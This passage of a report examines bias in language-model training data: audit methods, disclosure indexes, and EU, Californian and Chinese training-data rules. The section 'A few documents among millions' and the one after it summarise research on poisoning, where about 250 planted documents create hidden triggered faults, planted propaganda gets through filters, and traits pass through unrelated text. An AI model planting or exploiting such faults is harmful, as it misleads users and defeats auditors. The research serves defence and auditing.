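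If developers reported how much text they had in each language and where it came from, testers could concentrate on languages that have little text or get most of it from a few sources. This may be a better use for such reports than trying to certify a mix as unbiased. A tester who finds a slant can then tell the developer which part of the mix to examine.

### Who gets to decide?

The most serious objection to input oversight is political, because someone who can remove a bias from a corpus can also add one. Ceron and colleagues cite an estimate that around 13% of eligible British voters may have used conversational AI to inform their choices, so a government or company could have a strong motive to add a bias.

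Hausenloy and colleagues propose that government safety agencies set the criteria for filtering and that auditors check whether developers apply them. That is reasonable for filtering out instructions on making weapons. But if the same agencies set criteria for political writing, the governing party could influence what chatbots say about it. Governments that control the press would have an obvious use for this power, and one of them, China's, already regulates training data. The evidence from Waight and colleagues suggests that a state can influence even foreign models just by controlling what people publish. Direct control over the training mix would give a state more influence.

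Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that people disagree about what counts as harmful, and say they would rather make such decisions transparent than prescribe universal definitions. But someone still has to choose a definition of harm for a mandatory filter.

Leaving the decision to companies does not avoid the problem. On 20 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would use its Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain Grok on the result. Ngo's *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok* (2025) reports that he complained of "far too much garbage" in models trained on uncorrected data. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*, he also asked users of his social network X to submit "divisive facts" for the training, describing these facts as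 "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true".

The announcement does not prove that xAI trained a model this way. Removing errors is a sensible aim, and every developer filters text according to somebody's judgement. But the plan is troubling because one owner could decide what counts as an error across a whole corpus, and users would have no say. An auditor would need to see the rewritten text, because a list of sources could still show a rewritten Wikipedia article as "Wikipedia".

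The experiment with Grokipedia suggests that such rewriting could matter. When researchers trained models on its political articles, the models no longer accepted left-wing users' arguments more readily than right-wing users' arguments. Some people would call this a successful correction, but others would object to a company's owner making it, even if they liked the result.

Kasy argues that those who control the inputs to AI also control its objectives. By inputs he means computing power, expertise and energy as well as data, so a public body that oversaw only the texts would have limited power. He observes that a language model's owner builds in values most explicitly in post-training. An owner may not need to change the corpus to influence what a model says. Waight and colleagues note that xAI acknowledged a change to Grok's response software that had steered the chatbot towards a particular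 political topic.

There is no neutral mix of training texts that a regulator could use as a default. Using the web as it is favours people who publish a lot and allow crawlers to copy their work. Giving every opinion equal space would be no better, since Ceron and colleagues point out that this could include defences of Nazism. A ban on government text would remove useful official information along with propaganda. In a small study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health bodies influence models too, and most people would want a chatbot to get a country's schedule right.

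### Four ways to share the decision

Ceron and colleagues make the most modest proposal, which is that developers document what their corpora contain and explain their choices, without rules on what to include. Users could then choose between models, and researchers could investigate how the models behave. This gives a government little power to impose an opinion, but it may also change little. A user who learns that a corpus contains more left-leaning than right-leaning documents still has to decide whether that is a problem, and may have no better model to switch to.

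A second approach is to build many models with different mixes, so that no company or state sets the balance for everyone. Washington describes several built for particular communities, including SEA-LION for Southeast Asia and EthioLLM, which covers five of the more than 80 languages of Ethiopia. These projects can serve people whom large companies neglect. But separate developers don't guarantee separate views. Ceron and colleagues found similar political stances in the corpora they compared. Small projects also often start from a large company's model. The makers of UCCIX, a model for Irish, tested four models and chose to build on Meta's Llama, so UCCIX starts with whatever Llama learned from its own mix.

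Washington would prefer developers to imitate libraries, which select and catalogue works to serve the public. The closest example is BLOOM, a model with more than 300 co-authors. Its developers published their corpus, ROOTS, and consulted people who knew the languages and communities it covered. ROOTS holds 1.6 terabytes of text, so deliberate selection is possible for corpora much larger than a small specialist collection.

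A library can put a minority's book on the same shelf as a popular one, and a reader can pick up either. But a chatbot usually combines its sources into one answer, and the majority view may displace the other completely. Adding diverse texts therefore doesn't guarantee diverse answers. Washington also wants "balanced and positive representations" of everyone, but those aims can conflict, because an accurate history of a war can't be positive about everyone who took part.

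The fourth proposal is to let the public decide. Kasy suggests panels of randomly selected people, like juries, who would study a question before deciding it. He also suggests liquid democracy, in which people vote on an issue themselves or pass their vote to someone they trust. Taiwan has tried something similar. In 2023 it began holding public forums on AI called Alignment Assemblies, and it worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on ways to adjust models using citizens' views.

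A panel can't review trillions of tokens, but it could help choose the tests that developers use to set the proportions of the training mix, and add tests on dialects or the treatment of different groups. A panel would probably find a model's answers easier to judge than proportions of text, as in the experiment where Americans from both political sides rated answers to divisive questions. Choosing the panel is harder. If people in a hundred countries use a model, a panel from the developer's country doesn't represent most of the people the model affects.

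A public body could combine these proposals by requiring disclosure, letting a citizens' panel choose some of the tests, and leaving the choice of individual texts to developers. This would give the government less control over opinions than a mandatory political filter would, and make it harder for a company to change the mix of training texts unnoticed.

### Which approach suits which problem?

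Different problems call for different first steps:

| Problem | Where to start | Reason | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copied passage, such as song lyrics | Attribution by searching for matching text | A few documents contain the same words | Most companies keep their training texts secret |
| A national slant, such as more praise for a government in its own language | Output testing, followed by changes to the training mix | Tests can measure the slant in closed models, and its sources are too numerous to trace one by one | The slant may come from post-training or appear in every language tested |
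| A missing dialect | Input oversight, followed by output testing | Absent texts leave nothing to trace, but a count can reveal the gap | Authentic texts are hard to identify, and restoring them may bring in stereotypes |
| Defamation of one person | Correction of the answer, followed by attribution | The person needs a remedy now, and a faulty page may be the source | The model may have invented the claim |
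| Stereotyped career advice | Output testing with only the applicant's sex changed | The test measures the unequal treatment directly | It doesn't identify the cause |

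## Can outsiders check what a model was trained on, and what would a check miss?

A developer's report on its training mix helps to reduce bias only if it is accurate. An auditor can check the report by measuring a random sample of the texts, as long as the developer hands over the corpus it really used. Verifying that this is the same corpus is much harder, and most developers don't publish enough for an outsider to start checking.

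### How an audit would work

The auditor first needs a record of the texts' sources, the developer's filters and their thresholds, how often the developer repeated each text, and which texts another model wrote. Such records are often poor even for public data. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of training texts, examined more than 1,800 datasets, mostly for post-training. According to MIT Sloan's *Bringing transparency to the data used to train artificial intelligence*, the listings omitted the licence more than 70% of the time, and more than half of the licences they gave were wrong. The researchers cut the share with no known licence to 30% by tracing the sources themselves. Licences have little to do with bias, but a developer who doesn't know who owns a dataset may also not know who wrote it.

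The auditor then draws a random sample, which must reflect the proportions in which the model saw the texts. The Olmo 3 developers used some pages up to seven times and left out many others, so a sample from their original pool would misrepresent the mix. An auditor who wants to measure shares of tokens must also give longer documents more weight, because a book supplies far more tokens than a short blog post.

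Next, software sorts the sampled documents by topic, language and stance, and people check its work. They need to look at documents that the software did not flag as well as those it did. Suppose that 2% of documents oppose immigration, and that a classifier recognises 75% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of all the others. It flags 2.48% of the documents in total, and about 40% of those are mistakes. If the human checks reveal both error rates, the auditor can work back to the true share:

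$$\frac{\text{flagged share}-\text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate}-\text{false alarm rate}}=\frac{0.0248-0.01}{0.75-0.01}=0.02$$

This correction is sensitive to small errors. If the auditor estimated the false alarm rate at 1.5% when it was really 1%, the formula would give a share of 1.3%. For rare kinds of text, most of the human effort should therefore go into measuring false alarms.

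Finally, the auditor reports each share with its uncertainty. Take the 1.64% of Chinese documents that matched state-coordinated text in the corpus Waight and colleagues searched. An auditor who found the same share in a random sample of 10,000 documents would calculate a 95% interval of

$$0.0164\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0164\times0.9836}{10{,}000}}$$

or about 1.4% to 1.9%. The size of the corpus hardly matters, so 10,000 documents are about as informative for a corpus of 3 billion documents as for one of 200 million. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many documents.

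A sample of this size can also show which way the training data leans politically. If it contained 384 left-leaning and 217 right-leaning documents, the proportions that Ceron and colleagues found in Dolma 3, the left-to-right ratio would be 1.77, with an interval of about 1.5 to 2.1. That interval covers only sampling error. Classifier errors could shift the ratio by a similar amount, and a larger sample would not reduce them.

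The sample is much less informative about small parts of the corpus. If only 50 of the 10,000 documents are in Swahili and 10 of those come from a government, the government's share of the Swahili text could be from about 10% to over 30%. State-coordinated text was far more common in documents about political leaders than in the corpus as a whole. An auditor looking for bias should therefore draw a separate sample for each language and each disputed topic.

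### Is it the real corpus?

A dishonest developer could show the auditor a balanced corpus and train on a different one. Searching for the hidden texts is unlikely to help because, as Hausenloy and colleagues point out, data fits on ordinary hard drives, whereas computing power requires large buildings full of specialised equipment.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer give the auditor a full record of the training run, including the texts, the code and the copies of the model saved during training. Repeating every run in full would be far too expensive, since a government would need as much computing power for audits as all the developers combined. The paper therefore suggests tests that need less computing power.

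One test uses the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a text $d$ and a saved copy of the model $W$, the auditor calculates

$$M(d,W)=\bar L_{\text{unseen}}(W)-L(d,W)$$

Here $L(d,W)$ is the model's loss on the text, and $\bar L_{\text{unseen}}(W)$ is its average loss on texts the developer kept out of training. If the record is accurate, $M$ should jump between the copies saved just before and just after the model was supposedly trained on the text. Choi and colleagues found this jump in a GPT-2 model trained on 8.8 billion tokens and in Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. Checking 1% of the texts was enough, and took about 1.3% as much computing as the training run.

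They also make it hard to invent a matching corpus afterwards. The developer has to put the texts in a random order that a program calculates from a digital fingerprint of the whole corpus. Changing a single character produces a completely different order, which would not fit the saved copies of the model.

The memory test cannot reveal texts that the developer leaves out of the record, because the auditor has no copies of them to test. To detect these texts, the auditor retrains short segments of the run and compares the results with the saved copies of the model, allowing for the small differences that occur whenever someone repeats a run. In one experiment, this exposed a segment to which the researchers had added 5% undeclared program code.

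The difficulty is choosing which segments to retrain. If half of them contain undeclared texts, retraining five at random will find at least one such segment 97% of the time. If only one in a hundred contains them, the chance is 5%. A large addition to one segment makes the model's parameters change unusually fast, so the auditor knows where to look. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected.

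Two other limits matter for bias. The method does not work for reinforcement learning, where the texts don't exist until the model generates them, so it would miss part of post-training. The memory effect seems to weaken near the end of training, when texts tend to influence a model most. More encouragingly, the effect was stronger in larger models.

All this requires the developer to trust the auditor with its texts, code and model. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on computers that both sides trust, with no internet connection. The auditor could then publish the shares and keep the texts confidential.

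### Proof without disclosure

Cryptography might remove the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information. In principle, a developer could prove that a model was trained on a particular corpus without showing anyone the model or the texts.

In practice, proving a whole training run takes far too long. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image classifier. Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model, which is tiny by current standards, for 18,000 steps. Even at 15 minutes a step, proving that run would take more than six months.

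Liang and colleagues' more limited method proves only how a model performs on test texts. The developer first commits to a fixed version of the model without revealing it. The auditor then chooses the texts, and the developer proves what score the model gets on them. Proving the main calculations for 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. An auditor could use this method to compare how well a model predicts the writing of two social groups, and the developer could not adjust the model after seeing the test. The method is a secure form of output testing and provides no information about the training mix.

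Some proposals come closer to checking the texts. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to a dataset that an authority has approved, and saves time by not proving every training step. This could suit a hospital that is allowed to use only certain records. For political bias, someone would first have to decide which mix deserves approval.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for customers who pay a cloud company to adapt a model to their needs. The company records its calculations, and the customer uses secure hardware to repeat randomly chosen pieces of them. A similar check might work for post-training, which is short compared with pretraining and strongly affects bias.

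### Clues in the finished model

Outsiders can learn something about the mix even if the developer won't cooperate. One clue is the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, which many companies publish so that customers can estimate their costs. To build one, a developer runs a program on a large sample of text. The program starts with single characters as tokens, finds the pair of adjacent tokens that occurs most often, joins it into one token, and repeats this thousands of times. The order of the joins therefore depends on the mix of text in the sample.

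Suppose, with invented numbers, that "t" followed by "h" occurs 20 times per thousand characters in English prose and 4 times in program code, while a semicolon followed by a line break occurs 12 times in code and never in prose. If the tokenizer joined the semicolon and the line break first, that pair must have been more common in the sample. With $c$ as the share of code,

$$12c>20(1-c)+4c$$

so code made up more than 71% of the sample. Each further join adds more inequalities. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use a program to find the shares that fit them best. They estimated that 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was not in English, compared with about 1% for GPT-2.

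Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they had built themselves. The typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for a mix of five languages and about 1.3 points for a mix of five kinds of English text, such as books and academic papers. The error was larger for the English texts because they share more of their common letter pairs than the languages do. Left-wing and right-wing articles probably share nearly all of theirs, so a tokenizer is unlikely to reveal a corpus's political balance.

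The text used to build a tokenizer can also differ from the text used to train the model. Meta copied the first 100,000 joins of Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, so those joins reflect OpenAI's choices rather than Meta's.

A tokenizer can also give a rough idea of how much unwanted material is in the training data. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, a 2025 paper, estimated from tokens that 3.13% of the Chinese text in a public corpus was polluted, when the true figure was 2.14%. An estimate almost 50% too high is accurate enough to raise an alarm, but not to enforce a limit.

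*LLMSurgeon* (2026) estimates the training mix from text the model writes, assuming that the model's code resembles the code it was trained on, and likewise for other kinds of text. The paper acknowledges that a model may write each kind of text in a different proportion from that in its training data. Post-training probably widens the difference, since it teaches the model to write like an assistant. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey of research on choosing the mix, still describes such estimates as an indirect way to examine closed models for potential biases.

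Other tests look for particular texts. A memorisation probe, such as the one Waight and colleagues used for phrases from state media, can show that a model very probably trained on certain passages. It cannot measure their share of the corpus, because models memorise some passages much more easily than others.

A membership test estimates whether a model trained on a given document, usually by checking whether the model predicts its text unusually well. Predictable writing, such as a dull press release, could therefore look like training text even if the model never trained on it. *LLMSurgeon* warns that such tests also work better for some kinds of text than others. If a test recognises 80% of the code files a model trained on but only 40% of the news articles, an auditor who counts positive results without correcting for this will overestimate code relative to news by a factor of two.

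### How much do developers disclose?

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information about their leading models. Twelve of these concern how the company acquired its data. Another five concern the data itself: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether outsiders have access to it, and whether they could reproduce it. These are the scores for the 12 companies that make language models:

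| Company and model | How it acquired the data | What the data contains |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 0% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 58% | 40% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% |
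| Mistral, Medium 3 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% |

Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek earned their only point in the last column for publishing the size of their data. So at most two companies, IBM and Writer, disclosed the mix of languages or subjects, which someone investigating bias would want to know first.

The average score on all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some companies withdrew information, but 55 of the questions were new and others had become stricter, so the fall exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. The companies have since replaced these models. The scores are therefore better evidence of how companies treat requests for information than of what any current model contains.

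Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. IBM's full marks suggest disclosure is still possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses. A full score doesn't mean the data is balanced, or that anyone has checked the company's description against the corpus.

Developers who let anyone download their models are not necessarily more open about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The report does praise a Swiss public consortium for releasing a national model with its data and training code, as the Allen Institute for AI did with Olmo 3.

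### A few documents among millions

Even an honest developer with a complete record may not know about texts that someone has planted. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 planted documents could give models a fault that appears only under particular conditions, while 100 were not enough. The number needed was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones trained on far more ordinary text. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

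A random sample would almost certainly miss them. If a corpus of 200 million documents contains 250 planted ones, the chance that a sample of 10,000 includes none is

$$\left(1-\frac{250}{200{,}000{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx0.988$$

or about 99%. For a 95% chance of drawing even one, the auditor would need about 2.4 million documents, and would then have to recognise it. More generally, if an auditor finds nothing suspicious in 10,000 documents, the true share could still be as high as about 0.03%. In this corpus, that would be 60,000 documents.

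Planting an opinion is probably harder than planting a hidden fault, because the opinion has to compete with everything else in the corpus on the same subject. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested this with invented praise for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They mixed small amounts of it into web text from Dolma 3 and trained models of several sizes. They then gave the models ordinary post-training with no planted text. The table shows how often the smallest and largest models preferred the praised company:

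| Planted share of tokens | 65 million parameters, base model | After post-training | 1.3 billion parameters, base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 56.5% | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 64.8% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 73.9% | 63.9% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

In the larger base model, one planted token in every 100,000 raised the preference by 11 percentage points. After post-training, the increase was only about 2 points, which could be chance, since there were only 60 test questions. This is reassuring for finished chatbots, but people who download a base model would get the full effect. The models were also very small, and the researchers tested only preferences between companies.

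Graf and colleagues also estimated how easily planted text could get into a corpus. They simulated text that outsiders add to pages they don't own, without posting anything on real websites. About 0.13% of the pages in a Common Crawl release could have carried such text through the Dolma 3 filters. This figure estimates how exposed the corpus is, not how much propaganda it contains. Of the pages whose added text survived extraction, only 5.5% passed the filters when the text was planted and 7.2% when it was a genuine contribution from a visitor. The filters were therefore rejecting pages mainly for other reasons, not because they detected manipulation.

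Developers could filter visitors' contributions separately from the rest of a page, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare copies of a page from different dates to see what visitors have added. Website owners can help by moderating what people post. All of these measures apply before training and depend on knowing where a passage came from, which a sample of finished text files may not show.

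When a developer publishes its exact filters, researchers can study them, but so can people who want to get past them. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing the proportions of its training mix and giving the details of its filters only to auditors. Graf and colleagues also expect languages with little text online to be more vulnerable, because a campaign needs fewer pages to make up a large share of the text. These are often the languages in which auditors have the least text to compare.

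### Texts that look harmless

Hohensinner and colleagues point out that text written by other models adds a second layer of unknown sources. Rewriting can also hide where a claim came from. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite planted passages, about two-thirds of the false claims in them survived. An auditor searching for the original wording would miss these claims, even with a complete copy of the final corpus.

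A model can pass on a trait to another model through text unrelated to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference, such as liking owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to favour owls. The effect appeared when both models came from the same base model and generally not when they came from different ones, so the risk is greatest when a company trains a new model on the output of another model with the same base. An auditor would not find the preference by reading the numbers, but a record of which model wrote them would show which model to test.

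Ordinary-looking texts on a narrow subject can also have wide effects. In experiments by Kowal and colleagues, training on arithmetic mistakes made a model's answers more "evil". An auditor sorting documents by topic and stance would file these examples under mathematics and find no stance in them.

Output testing can detect a broad change of this kind even when no one knows the cause. Testers would compare the model's answers before and after each stage of training, using questions unrelated to the new texts. If the answers have changed, attribution can help explain why, especially when the cause is a small group of post-training examples. Attribution is less promising for traits passed on through lists of numbers, where the signal may be spread thinly over all the examples.

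Attribution has to start from a suspicious answer, and if a fault is hidden, testers may never see one. If a fault affects one question in a million, a test of 10,000 questions will miss it 99% of the time, much as a sample of 10,000 documents misses the texts that caused it. Controlling who can add text to the pages a developer collects is probably a better defence against such faults than inspecting the corpus or the answers.

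## What do laws require of training data?

By December 2026, the European Union and California required developers to publish summaries of their training data, and China required developers to screen theirs. The United States federal government had set conditions for the language models it buys, mainly about their answers. None of these rules required developers to publish the proportions of their training mix, which outsiders would need to judge the mix.

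### The European Union's public summary

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the questionnaire that companies must fill in, even if they give their models away. The questionnaire covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, but not documents that a chatbot looks up, unless the model also learns from them.

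Most of the stated purposes concern copyright, personal data and competition. But the Commission also wants the summaries to help companies that build products on a model assess the diversity of its data, to guard against discrimination. The questionnaire is poorly suited to this, because the Commission decided not to require "the exact mix and composition of data sources". For text, a developer ticks one of three sizes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Two datasets in the middle range can therefore differ in size by a factor of up to 10,000.

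Developers must name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data they used for a given medium, such as text or images. For pages that their own crawlers collected, they must list the domain names (such as "example.com") that supplied the most content. Large companies must list the top 10%, and small ones the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. With this list, anyone could count the government websites or look for missing newspapers.

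However, the list covers only pages that the developer crawled or had someone crawl for it. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that takes all its web text from there has to name the archive and outline how it selected pages, but doesn't have to name any websites.

The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether the company used particular works. The AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from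 the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Companies were slow to comply. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They found four, and a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

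The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. Small or publicly funded developers, such as the Swiss AI Initiative, tend to do best. The summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got C or C+ for transparency and C or D+ for usefulness. These grades measure how well a company completed the form, not how much a reader can learn about bias. Blankvoort and colleagues gave the image generator Bria 3.2 an A for usefulness, although its developer used only licensed data, which the form requires developers to disclose very little about.

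### What one summary reveals

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a good test of whether a reader could detect a skew, because OpenAI wrote it after enforcement began. It is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model's release in the EU.

| What a reader might want to know | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
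| Share of each language | "Strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of other languages |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl, without saying which releases, and general descriptions of others |
| Websites crawled | Kinds of website, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals", but no names |
| Content from partners | Archives and other material from unnamed organisations |
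| Text written by models | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models |
| Data made by people for training | Examples of professional work, without amounts |

A reader could not detect a political, national or linguistic skew from this. OpenAI could remove half of its Swahili text or double its Chinese state media, and every answer on the form could stay the same. The summary mentions "government and institutional" web pages, but not which governments they come from.

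The missing domain names are OpenAI's most serious omission, because the template explicitly requires them. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no company had named the specific websites it crawled. Most companies that used Common Crawl also didn't identify the version, so outsiders can't look up which pages it contained.

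A careful reader could still suspect a skew from one entry. OpenAI reports that it takes steps to apply websites' opt-outs from GPTBot to public datasets as well as to its own crawling. A newspaper that blocks GPTBot may therefore also be missing from the text OpenAI takes from Common Crawl, even if the archive has a copy. Reliable news outlets block GPTBot much more often than unreliable ones, so this policy could make OpenAI's news text less reliable on average. But the archives of OpenAI's unnamed partners may fill some of the gap, and readers can't tell from the summary how much.

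The names of the models that wrote synthetic text are also useful. A model can pass on a preference through seemingly unrelated text, so a tester who found an odd bias in GPT-6 Astra could check whether GPT-5.6 has it too.

The form can also mislead someone who reads only one answer. OpenAI answered "no" when asked whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with "the AI model", but under the next question, about its other products, it disclosed that it may use conversations from ChatGPT. Both answers can be true because GPT-6 Astra had no public users before its release.

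### What European regulators can see

Article 53 also requires companies to prepare a technical file and give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI of the Act, the file must include where the data came from, how the company selected it, and what methods it used to detect unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

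This file should be more useful against bias than the public summary. An official could ask how much Chinese text a corpus contains and whether anyone has checked it for propaganda. But journalists and academics can't read the file, and the Act doesn't specify how much bias is too much.

Article 10 has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include AI for screening job applicants, marking exams and assessing people's creditworthiness. Their providers must examine training, validation and testing data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. They must also look for gaps in the data, which must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible for the system's purpose.

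These are the EU's most direct rules on biased data, but lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They also would not cover an ordinary chatbot that praises one government more than another.

It is also unclear how much these requirements can achieve when a company builds on someone else's model. Suppose a firm turns GPT-6 Astra into a tool for screening job applications. It can examine the examples it adds, but it can't inspect OpenAI's trillions of tokens, and the public summary would not help it judge whether they are representative. Its best option would be to test the tool with pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or ethnicity, so it would largely have to meet a duty to check training data by testing the tool's outputs.

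### California's twelve items

California's law AB 2013 requires developers to post documentation about their training data on their own websites. It has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI that Californians can use, including free services, if the developer released or substantially modified it after the start of 2022. California's *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve items:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
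- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range
- the types of data points
- whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of the data
- whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
- how and why the developer cleaned or modified the data
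- when the data were collected
- when the developer first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data

According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, the law's definition of training includes fine-tuning, so it also covers post-training data. None of the items developers must disclose specifically concerns languages, countries or political views, so even a complete disclosure might not help someone looking for bias.

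California's AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary" of the datasets. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no enforcement mechanism of its own. The state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in five short paragraphs. OpenAI says it trains on trillions of tokens from public sources, partners, users, human trainers and synthetic data. It names no dataset, not even Common Crawl, which it named in its European summary. Anthropic's first disclosure was similarly general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The difference between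 OpenAI's two documents suggests that companies disclose more when they fill in a detailed form than when they respond to a list of topics, even if they answer parts of the form vaguely.

### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to overturn the law. Its main arguments are that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak, is too vague, and takes trade secrets without compensation (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

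California replies that the summaries are factual product information, which the state can require more easily than other kinds of speech. It also argues that they help people compare systems and work out where biases might come from. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting such transparency (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

In March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals". The law firm Jones Walker stresses that the judge found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, and did not declare the law constitutional. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, so developers still have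 to comply.

California's lawyers defend the law partly by arguing that it requires only a high-level description, which need not reveal any specific trade secret. A law that made developers publish the share of training text in each language or from each group of news outlets would be far more useful against bias, but it would also strengthen xAI's objections. Popular AI reports that one of the appeal judges asked where the state's power to demand information would end.

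### China screens the texts themselves

China's rules go beyond disclosure. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the Chinese public. These companies must use data from lawful sources and work to make it more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. They must also prevent discrimination and uphold "core socialist values". Regulators can inspect a company and make it explain the sources, size and types of its training data.

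A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, turns these duties into specific checks. A company must first assess each source, reject it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", and check the material again after collecting it. People then read a random sample of at least 4,000 texts from the whole corpus, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software also checks at least 10% of the corpus, and at least 98% of that must pass. A national standard based on the document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

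A corpus passes the human check only if at most 160 of 4,000 sampled texts fail. If 3% of the corpus were unacceptable, the sample would contain 120 failures on average and the corpus would almost certainly pass. At 5%, the average would be 200 and the corpus would fail more than 99% of the time. Neither the EU's public summary nor California's law requires a comparable test.

The problem is that political criticism can count as a failure alongside discrimination. The document's 31 risks include discrimination by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, but also inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the country's image. An article that demeans women and one that calls for an end to one-party rule could therefore fail the same check.

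The check is also one-sided, because a text does not fail for praising the government. Suppose a corpus contains 60 favourable and 40 critical articles about a policy, and the screening removes 30 of the critical ones. The favourable share rises from 60% to 86%. Companies that use foreign texts must also combine them with domestic ones, which adds writing from a censored press. These rules are the clearest existing example of the danger that a government will use its power over the inputs to create a political bias.

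China tests outputs too. In a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The permitted questions cover subjects such as China's political system and history, so a company has to make its chatbot give acceptable political answers rather than simply avoid politics.

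The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators use such checks when they decide whether to approve a public chatbot. The standard's effect on a model's politics is hard to isolate, even for a model as pro-China as DeepSeek V4 Pro, because post-training and other company decisions could also have shaped those politics.

### Neutral answers for the American government

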